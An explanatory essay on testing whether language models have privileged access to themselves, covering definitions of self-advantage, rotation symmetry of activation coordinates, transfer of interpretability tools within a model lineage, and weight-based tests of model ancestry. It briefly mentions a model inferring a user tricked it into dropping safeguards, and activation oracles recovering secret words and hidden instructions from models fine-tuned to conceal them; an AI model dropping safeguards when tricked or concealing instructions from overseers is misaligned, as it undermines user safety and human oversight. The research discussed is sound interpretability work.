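# Choosing the comparison model in tests of whether language models have privileged access to themselves

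## What is privileged self-access, and why does testing it need a second model?

Privileged self-access, or privileged access, is a way of learning facts about a language model that is available to the model itself but not equally available to an outside observer. The idea comes from the study of human introspection. A person with a toothache, for example, knows about it in a way the dentist does not. Researchers want to know whether language models have anything comparable, mostly because people already ask models to explain their answers. Those explanations are more useful if they contain information that an outsider could not have worked out just as easily.

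The common test compares how well a model predicts or describes itself with how well another model predicts or describes it. The model being described is the *target*, and the model describing it is the *explainer*. A *self-advantage* is the amount by which a model's score on itself exceeds another explainer's score on the same target. How much evidence a self-advantage gives for privileged access depends on which other explainer the experimenters chose.

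### Weights, checkpoints and activations

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. *Fine-tuning* continues training from a checkpoint on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that turn a text predictor into a chat assistant.

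Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product LoRA adds to a large frozen matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-16 LoRA add-on for it has about 131,000, less than 1 per cent of that number.

Two models are *siblings*, and share a *lineage*, if developers trained both from the same checkpoint. The parent checkpoint also counts as a sibling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used public Claude models from the AI company Anthropic and their unreleased siblings, which were trained differently from the same pretrained models to stop them refusing requests. An *unrelated* model was trained from its own random weights, even if it shares a brand name or training data with the other model.

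While a model processes text it holds, at each layer and each token position, a vector of numbers called an *activation*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer these vectors form a *residual stream*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector *h* after layer *ℓ* is

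*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention mainly moves information between token positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms it at each position. So the vector at any layer is the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. The assignment of meanings to directions is the model's *activation basis*, or its coordinates. Siblings largely inherit one assignment from their common checkpoint, while an unrelated model arrives at its own.

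### Why accurate self-description is not enough

A model can say true things about itself without introspecting. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to do so in training. A model can also infer from its own odd-looking earlier replies that a user has tricked it into dropping its safeguards, but anyone else with the transcript could infer the same.

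Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on him, and says he has a fever. He is right, and the fever did cause the reading, but he has not introspected. Their experiment tested whether models can judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Earlier work had counted a model as introspecting, in a modest sense, if it wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (a video-game creature), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after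 a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. But every model's accuracy in that second comparison was no better than chance, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that models can perform.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read a record of their own measured behaviour predicted their later rates with an average correlation of 0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record. The models also did no better with their own histories than with another model's, so whatever helped them was in the record.

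The outside observer doesn't have to be a language model. In one line of work, researchers compute labels from a model's activations, put labeled examples in the prompt, and count it as introspection when the model labels new cases correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple linear classifiers on only the input embeddings, the vectors before any layer has processed them. For labels taken from the main axes of variation in the activations, the classifiers matched or beat the model, so these labels could be predicted from the input text without access to the activations.

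In each of these cases, the self-report score looked meaningful until somebody scored an outsider on the same task. One well-known method avoids the need for a second observer. Lindsey added a vector that stands for a concept, such as text in capital letters, directly to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Singh and colleagues accept that this design secures privileged access, though they found that four open-weight models often mistook an unusual prompt for an injection. But the method needs an artificial disturbance. It shows that a report depends on an internal state, but it does not show how much better the model can judge its ordinary behaviour than an outsider can. Comparing the model with a second one addresses that question.

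### Three definitions

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) says that a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if M1 reports it correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. For example, the question might be whether M1 would answer a certain prompt with an even number. Giving M2 all of M1's training data is impractical, so the experimenters instead use *cross-training*, which means fine-tuning M2 on many examples of M1's behaviour, in the same number and mix that M1 receives. Binder and colleagues concede that even if a particular M2 fails, the fact might still have been derivable from the data.

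Song and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which introspection is a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Li (2026), in the blog post *Introspective Interpretability*, again compares the model with only one other. M1 has privileged access if its descriptions of M1 show greater "causal self-consistency" than M2's do, when both models have equal resources for training and answering and M2 has access to M1's inputs and outputs. A description is self-consistent if it fits the model's behaviour or mechanisms, and causally so if the two change together. For example, a model trained to stop flattering its users would also stop describing itself as a flatterer.

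| | The rival | Terms of the contest | What the model must do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A stronger model | Same question, same training examples about the target | Report facts about its own behaviour |
| Song and colleagues | Any process open to a third party | Rival may spend no more computation | Yield reliable information about internal states |
| Li | Another model | Equal training and answering resources; rival sees the target's inputs and outputs | Give descriptions that fit the target and change with it |

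The definition of Song and colleagues is the hardest to satisfy because of the word "any". An experiment can refute a claim of introspection by finding one low-compute method that does as well, as the linear classifiers did, but outperforming a finite set of methods cannot establish the claim. The definitions of Binder and colleagues and of Li are easier to apply in experiments, but the result may change with the choice of M2.

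They also differ over what an outsider may do. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented agents, each with randomly drawn preferences over things like refrigerators and holidays. The model's reports of how heavily it weighed each attribute correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, while an off-the-shelf model's guesses were close to useless. An outsider could recover those weights by sampling the model's choices, as the experimenters did, but not from a single conversation. Singh and colleagues conclude that the result does not show privileged access against the kind of third party that Song and colleagues have in mind. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because sampling many choices takes more computation than asking once, and the definition takes computation into account.

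### Tests with activations and tests with words

In an *activation-reading test*, the experimenters feed the target's activation vectors into the explainer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from inside Llama-3.1-8B, inserted it into the explainer as if it were a token, and trained the explainer to describe the kind of input that activates that direction. For a direction that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good answer is "city names". If the explainer's vectors have a different dimension, a trained linear map converts the target's vectors to that dimension.

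Singh and colleagues point out that a model already works in its own representational space, while a different model first has to learn an alignment with that space. They therefore regard a self-advantage in such tests as a consequence of architecture, not as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

A *text-only test* gives the explainer only written prompts, outputs or training examples. The predictions that Binder and colleagues studied fall into this category, as does another task from Li and colleagues, in which the explainer sees a question with a planted hint and says whether the target's answer would change without it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses more natural material. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named max and min, and the explainer had to judge whether renaming them a and b would change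 the mistake. Renaming them reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. No vectors pass between models in these tests, so an explainer gains nothing directly from shared coordinates, though it may gain a good deal from behaving like the target.

### Fixing the target or fixing the explainer

*S*(E, T) is the score of explainer E on target T. An experimenter can hold the target fixed and compare *S*(A, A), model A's score on itself, with *S*(B, A), model B's score on A. Li and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and several models as explainers, and cross-training by Binder and colleagues has the same form. The questions and correct answers stay the same, but the explainers may differ in every other way, including general ability, so A might score higher only because B is a weaker model. Binder and colleagues guarded against this by also running the comparison with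 the models' roles swapped.

The other direction holds the explainer fixed and compares *S*(A, A) with *S*(A, B). The clearest case is *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour. The model's behaviour drifted somewhat during training, and the paper then scored the trained model's explanations against both its original behaviour and its new behaviour. The same weights produce every explanation, so the explainer's ability stays constant. One target may still be more predictable than the other, so the paper also checked whether the drifted behaviour had become easier for any outside explainer to learn.

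Training a model to explain itself changes it, so it is unclear which version counts as the "self". Li and colleagues keep the original model as the target and accept that their "self-explaining" model is strictly a fine-tuned copy of it. Binder and colleagues instead train M1 first, then use the trained M1's behaviour as the target for both explainers.

A rough piece of bookkeeping shows what each direction can remove. Suppose a score is the sum of the explainer's skill, the target's ease, and a term for how well the pair match:

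*S*(E, T) = skill(E) + ease(T) + match(E, T)

Comparing two explainers on the same target leaves a difference in skill, and comparing one explainer's scores on two targets leaves a difference in ease. Running both models on both targets and computing *S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B) − *S*(B, A) removes both differences. Real scores may not be additive, but even if they were, the match term would remain.

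### A model is most similar to itself

Introspection would make a model's reports fit its own behaviour better than they fit another model's, but so would similarity alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) observe in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is always most similar to itself, so its reports should show this better fit even if it has no special access to itself.

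In an invented example, every explainer predicts the target's answer by working out its own answer and reporting that. With randomness switched off, the target scores 100 per cent on itself. A sibling that agrees with the target on 90 per cent of prompts scores 90, and an unrelated model that agrees on 60 per cent scores 60. The self-advantage is 40 points against the unrelated model and 10 against the sibling, though all three explainers used the same method.

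Binder and colleagues suspect that their models succeed in much this way, by simulating their own answer internally and reading a property off it, which they count as introspection. Singh and colleagues agree that this meets the condition of privileged access, because an outsider cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But a closely related model can nearly recover it, so Song, Mahowald and Hu accept as evidence only a same-model effect that remains after they control for similarity. They put more trust in a self-advantage the more closely the comparison model resembles the target.

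## Why do fine-tuned descendants share activation coordinates when independently trained models do not?

In an activation-reading test, an explainer that shares the target's coordinates has an advantage over one that does not. A transformer's behaviour does not determine its coordinates, so independent training runs arrive at different ones. Fine-tuned descendants of one checkpoint share coordinates because they start with the same ones and fine-tuning creates almost no pressure to change them.

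### Rotating a transformer without changing its outputs

An orthogonal matrix *Q* is a square matrix whose transpose undoes it, so that *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, the identity matrix. Multiplying vectors by *Q* rotates them, possibly with a reflection, and preserves every length and every angle. Take a trained transformer and replace each residual-stream vector *h* by *Qh*. The outputs stay the same if the weights change to compensate:

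1. Multiply every token's initial vector by *Q*, so that the stream starts at *Qh*.
2. Each attention or MLP block reads the stream through a matrix *W*in. Replace it with *W*in*Q*ᵀ. The block then receives (*W*in*Q*ᵀ)(*Qh*) = *W*in*h*, exactly as before.
3. Each block writes to the stream through a matrix *W*out. Replace it with *QW*out. Where the block used to add a vector *u*, it now adds *Qu*.
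4. The sum is *Qh* + *Qu* = *Q*(*h* + *u*), which is the old sum, rotated. The next block can therefore repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. The last matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Multiply it by *Q*ᵀ on the right, as in step 2, and the scores are the old scores.

The non-linear functions inside the blocks need no adjustment because they act on the same numbers as before. The scheme also works for attention, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that the scores governing how much one token attends to another do not change. The same *Q* must be used throughout the network because the additions carry each vector forward through all the layers, as *ConQuR* (2026) explains.

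The one condition concerns normalisation, the step that rescales a vector before a block reads it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change this size, so RMSNorm(*Qh*) = *Q* RMSNorm(*h*). RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would break the equality, but one can fold those scales into the next reading matrix first. The older LayerNorm is harder to handle because it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remedy of rewriting the LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model before rotating it.

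*QuaRot* (2024) rotates real language models to remove extreme values from their activations, which can then be rounded to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. It credits the general theorem to Ashkboos and colleagues. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent angles, so every trained model belongs to a very large family of models that behave identically but have different activations.

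### What fixes the coordinates

All members of a family make the same predictions and have the same prediction error, so the pretraining objective does not favour any of them. Which member a run reaches depends on the random starting weights and on early training, which builds the first useful features from the directions those weights supply. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, a rotated set is exactly as probable as the original. Two runs with different random starts should therefore arrive at different coordinates, even with the same architecture and data.

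This argument slightly overstates how little the choice of coordinates matters to training. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, sets the step size for each weight separately, so rotating the coordinates would change how the network trains. Some meanings may line up with axes as a result. But swapping two axes throughout the network, say coordinates 7 and 2,000, makes no difference to Adam or to the error, so Adam does not determine which axis gets which meaning.

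Fine-tuning starts from a model whose activation coordinates are already set. Rotating the residual stream would require coordinated changes to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and would not reduce the error. The gradient, the direction in which small weight changes reduce error fastest, therefore has no component along such a rotation. LoRA further restricts how the weights can change. To follow a rotation *Q*, a matrix *W*in that reads from the stream has to change by *W*in(*Q*ᵀ − *I*). For a general rotation this change has full rank, which a rank-16 LoRA update cannot produce. Fine-tuning does change what a model computes, and this moves some directions, but it usually uses far less data than pretraining, so the weights move comparatively little.

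### An example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model with only two dimensions, text about cities produces activations along (1, 0) and text about food produces activations along (0, 1). A descendant's coordinates are rotated 5 degrees from the original model's, and an independent model's are rotated 90 degrees. The *cosine* of two directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The original model has two detectors. The city detector takes the dot product of an activation with (1, 0), and the food detector takes the dot product with (0, 1). Both detectors then receive a city activation of length 10 from each model.

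| Model | City direction | Cosine with original | City detector | Food detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Descendant, turned 5° | (0.996, 0.087) | 0.996 | 9.96 | 0.87 |
| Independent, turned 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The detectors work almost perfectly on the descendant, but on the independent model they classify cities as food. An explainer trained only on the original model's vectors would make the same mistake. The independent model still distinguishes cities from food as well as the original does, because its two directions are also perpendicular.

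In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Their cosine averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when *d* is 4,096. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a cosine of 0 ± 0.02 for random directions in Gemma-3-12B. The same paper built *steering vectors*, which are added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, from four kinds of cue. Three of the four had pairwise cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, far larger than chance would produce.

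### Similarities between real models

Li and colleagues measured how close their explainers' activations were to those of the target, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each explainer and the target the same text and compared the vectors at the same layer and token position. Their first measure is the dot product. The formula they print doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths, but they report percentages, so they presumably did divide.

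Their second measure uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They took directions from the target's SAE, projected both models' activations onto each one, and computed the correlation between the two models' projections across tokens. A high correlation means the direction becomes active at the same tokens in both models.

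| Explainer | Dot-product similarity to Llama-3.1-8B | SAE-pattern similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, through a fitted projection | 21.5% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If these percentages are cosines, Llama-3-8B is about 15 degrees from the target and the Instruct model about 31 degrees. Two independently trained models would be much more than 15 degrees apart, so the two 8B base models almost certainly share weights. The Instruct model's angle combines any drift in coordinates with changes in how the model processes text after instruction tuning, so it doesn't measure rotation alone.

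Activations within a single model also tend to share a large constant component, which can raise the dot-product figure even if individual concepts have moved. The second measure, a correlation, ignores constant offsets. It gives nearly the same result for both siblings, so the agreement seems to extend to individual directions.

Llama-3.1-70B's activation vectors have 8,192 entries and the target's have 4,096, so their dot product cannot be computed directly. Li and colleagues first fitted a linear map that brought the two models' activations as close together as possible on ordinary web text, then measured similarity through that map. They used no such map for Qwen3-8B. The gap between Llama-3.1-70B's 21.5 per cent and Qwen3-8B's 0.1 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the 70B model is more like the target than Qwen is. Explainers whose activations were more similar to the target's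 generally also described its features better.

### Similar information in different coordinates

Rotating Llama-3.1-8B by a random *Q*, with the compensating changes to its weights, would produce a copy that gives the same answer to every prompt. The copy's similarity to the original would still be close to zero on both of Li and colleagues' measures. Qwen3-8B's 0.1 per cent therefore shows only that its coordinates do not match Llama's, not that it holds different information.

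Other measures ignore rotation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) never compares a vector from one model with a vector from the other. For each model separately, one records the activations for *n* texts, subtracts their average, and fills an *n* × *n* table with the dot product of every pair of texts. Call the tables *K* and *L*. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖)

which is the cosine of the two tables, each treated as one long vector. Since (*Qh*₁)·(*Qh*₂) = *h*₁·*h*₂, rotating a model leaves its table unchanged, and the rotated Llama would have a CKA of exactly 1 with the original. In the two-dimensional example, CKA would register that cities and food are perpendicular in both models and would not notice the 90-degree turn. It also works for models of different widths.

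Fitting a linear map is a more lenient test. It uses a sample of text to find a matrix *A* and an offset *p* such that *Ah* + *p* approximates the second model's activation, then checks the map on new text. The fit can undo both rotation and stretching. Retraining a detector on the second model has a similar effect. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show that if *z*′ = *Q*ᵀ*z*, then a linear detector *a*ᵀ*z* has a counterpart (*Q*ᵀ*a*)ᵀ*z*′ with identical predictions. A detector that uses all the coordinates therefore loses nothing under rotation if it is rotated too, but information that was in one or two coordinates may be spread over hundreds.

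Experiments with fitted maps suggest that separately trained models learn much the same content. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the residual streams of small and large models and used them to transfer SAEs, detectors and steering vectors. They conclude that the models learn "highly similar representation spaces". Starting a large model's SAE from a transferred one could halve the compute needed to train it, and transferred detectors and steering vectors could effectively match the performance of ones made in the large model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses the same kind of map to steer larger models with vectors found in smaller ones.

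The maps have limits. Chen and colleagues also tried to transfer steering vectors for instruction following from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B to that of Gemma-2-9B. The results were generally weak, and no transferred vector beat one made in the receiving model. They suspect this was because they computed the vectors at the final tokens of a chat prompt, which rarely occur in the web text they used to fit the map. Models from one family also share a tokeniser, and probably much of their training data, so mapping between two Gemma models is easier than mapping between Llama and Qwen.

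In an activation-reading test, an unrelated explainer has to learn during training how to map the target's activation coordinates to its own. Li and colleagues trained a separate projection for each layer of the target. For a sibling, this map is close to the identity from the start.

### Interpretability tools carry over within a lineage

Researchers often build a tool on a base model and then use it on a chat model fine-tuned from that base. If the two models had different activation coordinates, the tool would fail on the chat model as the detectors did on the independent model.

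Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model mostly work on its fine-tuned descendants too. A standard check replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and records how much the prediction error, or loss, rises. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) ran this check with SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. The loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, a difference of less than 3 per cent. *Gemma Scope* (2024) compared SAEs trained on the base model with SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations, using 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat-model SAEs, although they left relatively more of the activations' variation unexplained. The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes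 how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some new chat features that matter little for predicting the next token.

The technique extends to much larger models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million directions on the base model of GPT-4o, then applied it to the activations of further-trained versions as they processed conversations.

Averages of this kind can hide losses on the concepts that fine-tuning affects most. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a base-model SAE reproduced the direction that governs refusal in a Gemma chat model with a cosine of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after further training on chat data. Questions in a test of privileged access may well concern such concepts, so a sibling that matches the target on ordinary web text could still be at some disadvantage.

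Activation oracles depend on shared coordinates even more directly. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions in words about another model's activations. The version in Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, works as follows. The researchers run the target on some text and collect its activations at a chosen layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as whether the text is positive in sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the matching placeholder:

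*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing by ‖*v*‖ discards the activation's length, so the oracle can use only its direction. An oracle with different coordinates could not interpret that direction until it was trained to.

Karvonen and colleagues started each oracle as a copy of its target and trained it with LoRA on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model was following, yes-or-no classifications, and questions about which words came before or after the activations. All the training activations came from the original chat model. The researchers then applied the oracles, without retraining, to fine-tuned variants of that model.

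One set consisted of 20 variants of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals. The word did not appear in the text that the variants processed, so the oracle must have got it from their activations, which it could still interpret after the fine-tuning. On variants of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. These scores do not show how much the fine-tuning reduced the oracle's accuracy, since the original models had no secrets to find.

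Shared coordinates are not sufficient, however. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also start their explainers as copies of the target, and insert a vector from a later layer where the model expects a word embedding. Without further training, a copy responds with nonsense, because it has never received such a vector in that position. They first had to fine-tune it on summaries of the text that produced each activation. In early experiments by Li and colleagues, explainers also struggled with vectors from parts of the target other than the residual stream. This is expected from the symmetry, because the additions tie all layers of the stream to one set of coordinates but place no such constraint on the vectors inside a block.

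### When transfer weakens

Steering vectors transfer less well between sibling models than SAEs do. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning, then inserted them into other models of the same family. They scaled the results so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means the improvement the receiving model gets from vectors trained on itself. The Math models are versions with additional training on mathematics.

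| Trained on → inserted into | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math → Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Transfer averages 0.54 between Base and Instruct, 0.44 between Base and Math, and only 0.06 between Instruct and Math. In one case for that last pair, vectors from the other model made the model worse. Instruct and Math each moved away from Base in their own direction, so it makes sense that they are further from each other than either is from Base.

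Shared coordinates cannot be the whole explanation, though. In all three families, vectors from Base worked much better in Instruct than vectors from Instruct did in Base, yet cosine similarity is symmetric. The effect of an added vector also depends on what the later layers do with it. Perhaps vectors trained on an Instruct model don't supply habits that the model already has but a base model lacks, such as starting a solution in an orderly way.

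Repeatedly training a model on poor data can make its original SAE fit its activations progressively worse. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each using only text generated by the model from the previous round. As a control, they gave a second copy of each model the same amount of training on real text. Compared with the control, the original SAE fitted Pythia's activations worse with every round. In Gemma, the damage depended strongly on depth and was largest at the late layer.

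Their analysis of a simplified, linear autoencoder relates this loss to the angle between the old and new directions. In the two-dimensional example, a detector fixed at (1, 0) misses a share of the activation's squared length equal to the squared sine of the angle. That share is 0.8 per cent at 5 degrees, 25 per cent at 30 degrees, and 100 per cent at 90 degrees.

Further training of the SAE largely restored its fit. But in Pythia, the few best dictionary entries for a given concept still carried less information about it than they did in the control, even though the full set carried as much. The training was more severe than most sibling models undergo. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times that of the control. The control was trained for equally long, so the comparison isolates the effect of synthetic text and does not show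 how far long training on real text moves a model.

Ordinary chat tuning can also break the transfer. SAEs trained on the base version of Mistral-7B work well on its chat version, but those trained on the base version of the first-generation Gemma 2B fail on its chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base weights.

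## Which models are really siblings?

A model's name is a poor guide to its lineage. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of shared weights between the 7B versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, or between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B. The chat model Vicuna-7B is a fine-tune of Llama 2 in version 1.5 but not in version 1.1, so the two versions are unrelated. Models from different companies can also be related. Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama-2-70B.

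### How models can be related

The table sets out the usual relations. Its last column gives only a general expectation, because agreement also depends on the prompts.

| Relation | Weights | Training data | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and fine-tune | Shared | The parent's, plus a smaller set | Close, except where fine-tuning aimed to change it |
| Two fine-tunes of one parent | Shared | Same pretraining; later data may differ | Often close, but each has moved its own way |
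| Branches of one run with different data order | Shared | Same | Very close |
| Model before and after continued pretraining | Shared | The first model's, plus a large new set | Can move far, especially on the new subject |
| Runs from different random seeds | Not shared | Same | Similar overall |
| Different sizes in one release | Usually not shared | Mostly the same | Similar style, different ability |
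| Teacher and distilled student | Shared only if the student started from the teacher's weights | The student learns from the teacher's outputs | The student imitates the teacher |
| Pruned model and its source | Partly shared | The source's, often plus some retraining | Close if retraining repairs the damage |
| Merged model and its sources | A blend of the sources' weights | All the sources' data | A mixture |

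Branches of one run are about as close as two different models get. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) compared two branches of a 2-billion-parameter model that differed only in how the data were shuffled. After the checkpoints within each branch were averaged, the branches' benchmark scores were 49.49 and 49.55. Even these two were not interchangeable, because one was better at general knowledge and the other at mathematics and code.

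However, shared weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's next-token predictions were closer to those of the independently trained Llama-1-7B than to those of its own descendants, Vicuna 1.5 and CodeLlama. In a text-only test, an unrelated model could therefore match the target more closely than a sibling does.

Distillation can produce similar behaviour without shared weights, because it trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and the student may start from its own random weights. According to *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models were distilled from larger Qwen3 models. Such a student counts here as unrelated to its teacher, though it may predict the teacher well. DistilGPT2 is an exception, because Zhu and colleagues found that its weights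 are not independent of GPT-2's.

Pruning removes parts of a model, and merging combines the weights of several. Both usually leave detectable traces of the source models. *SELF* (2025), a method for comparing weights, identified pruned versions of Llama-2-7B and the merged model EvoLLM-jp-7B as relatives of their sources. Two models can also be related in only some layers. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, contains some layers from Mistral-7B.

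### Testing ancestry from the weights

If developers do not document where a model came from, anyone who has both models' weights can test whether the two started from independent random weights. Zhu and colleagues' test uses a symmetry like the one that makes a model's coordinates arbitrary. Reordering the thousands of hidden units in an MLP, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change the output. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and Adam's updates do not depend on the order.

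If models A and B are independent, training was as likely to produce any reordering of A as the real A, so the real A should resemble B no more than a reordered copy does. The simplest version of the test measures the distance between the weights of A and B, then repeats the measurement with 99 randomly reordered copies of A. If the real A is closer to B than all 99 copies are, the *p*-value is 0.01, meaning that a result this extreme would occur once in a hundred tries if the models were independent.

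A faster version pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B, one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while in independent models the pairing is random. A random pairing of five units would match them all in order about once in 120 tries, and with thousands of units this practically never happens. The researchers compute the rank correlation between the pairing and the original order, convert it to a *p*-value, and combine the results from all layers.

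They applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the faster test gave each of those a *p*-value too small for a standard 64-bit number to hold. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens after Llama 2's training ended, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2.

The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two 7B models on the same dataset, starting from different random weights. Shared data alone did not make the models look related. At four checkpoints, up to 18 billion tokens, the tests gave values between 0.027 and 0.93, about what one would expect from independent models.

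A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could copy it and then reorder its hidden units. The researchers' second test is meant to detect related models despite such reordering. In Llama models, two matrices feed each hidden unit, and the unit multiplies their results. Any reordering that preserves the output should have to move both matrices' rows together. The test therefore pairs the units of models A and B twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree, as they should in related models whatever order the units are in.

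This second test has not been proven to give exact *p*-values, but its results behaved like *p*-values on the 141 independent pairs. The researchers then replaced the MLPs of Vicuna 1.5 one at a time with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the originals, and the test still identified each replacement as related to Llama 2. The test also works on models of different widths and on individual blocks, so the researchers could identify which of the 32 blocks in Llama-3.1-8B probably supplied the 28 blocks in Llama-3.2-3B. None of their tests can tell whether a related model is a parent or a sibling.

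Some other weight comparisons detect a shared training recipe rather than shared descent. *Who Built This Model* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) summarised each model by how the overall size of its weight matrices varies from layer to layer. Different sizes of one model series had more similar profiles than models from independent sources. But an existing similarity score, based on the attention weights themselves, was about as low for different sizes of one series as for independent models. Initialising each size separately but training them all with the same recipe would explain both results.

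*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared statistics of attention weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5-14B, found a correlation of 0.927, and concluded that Huawei had apparently derived its model from Qwen. Chen and colleagues found that a fingerprint based on the spread of weights in each layer did not cleanly distinguish independent models from models of different sizes in the same series. The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the two models are siblings.

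### Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have near-identical activations, which suggests common weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) uses the name "Llama 3" for the 3.1 models, so its description of pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens does not establish where the 3.1 weights came from.

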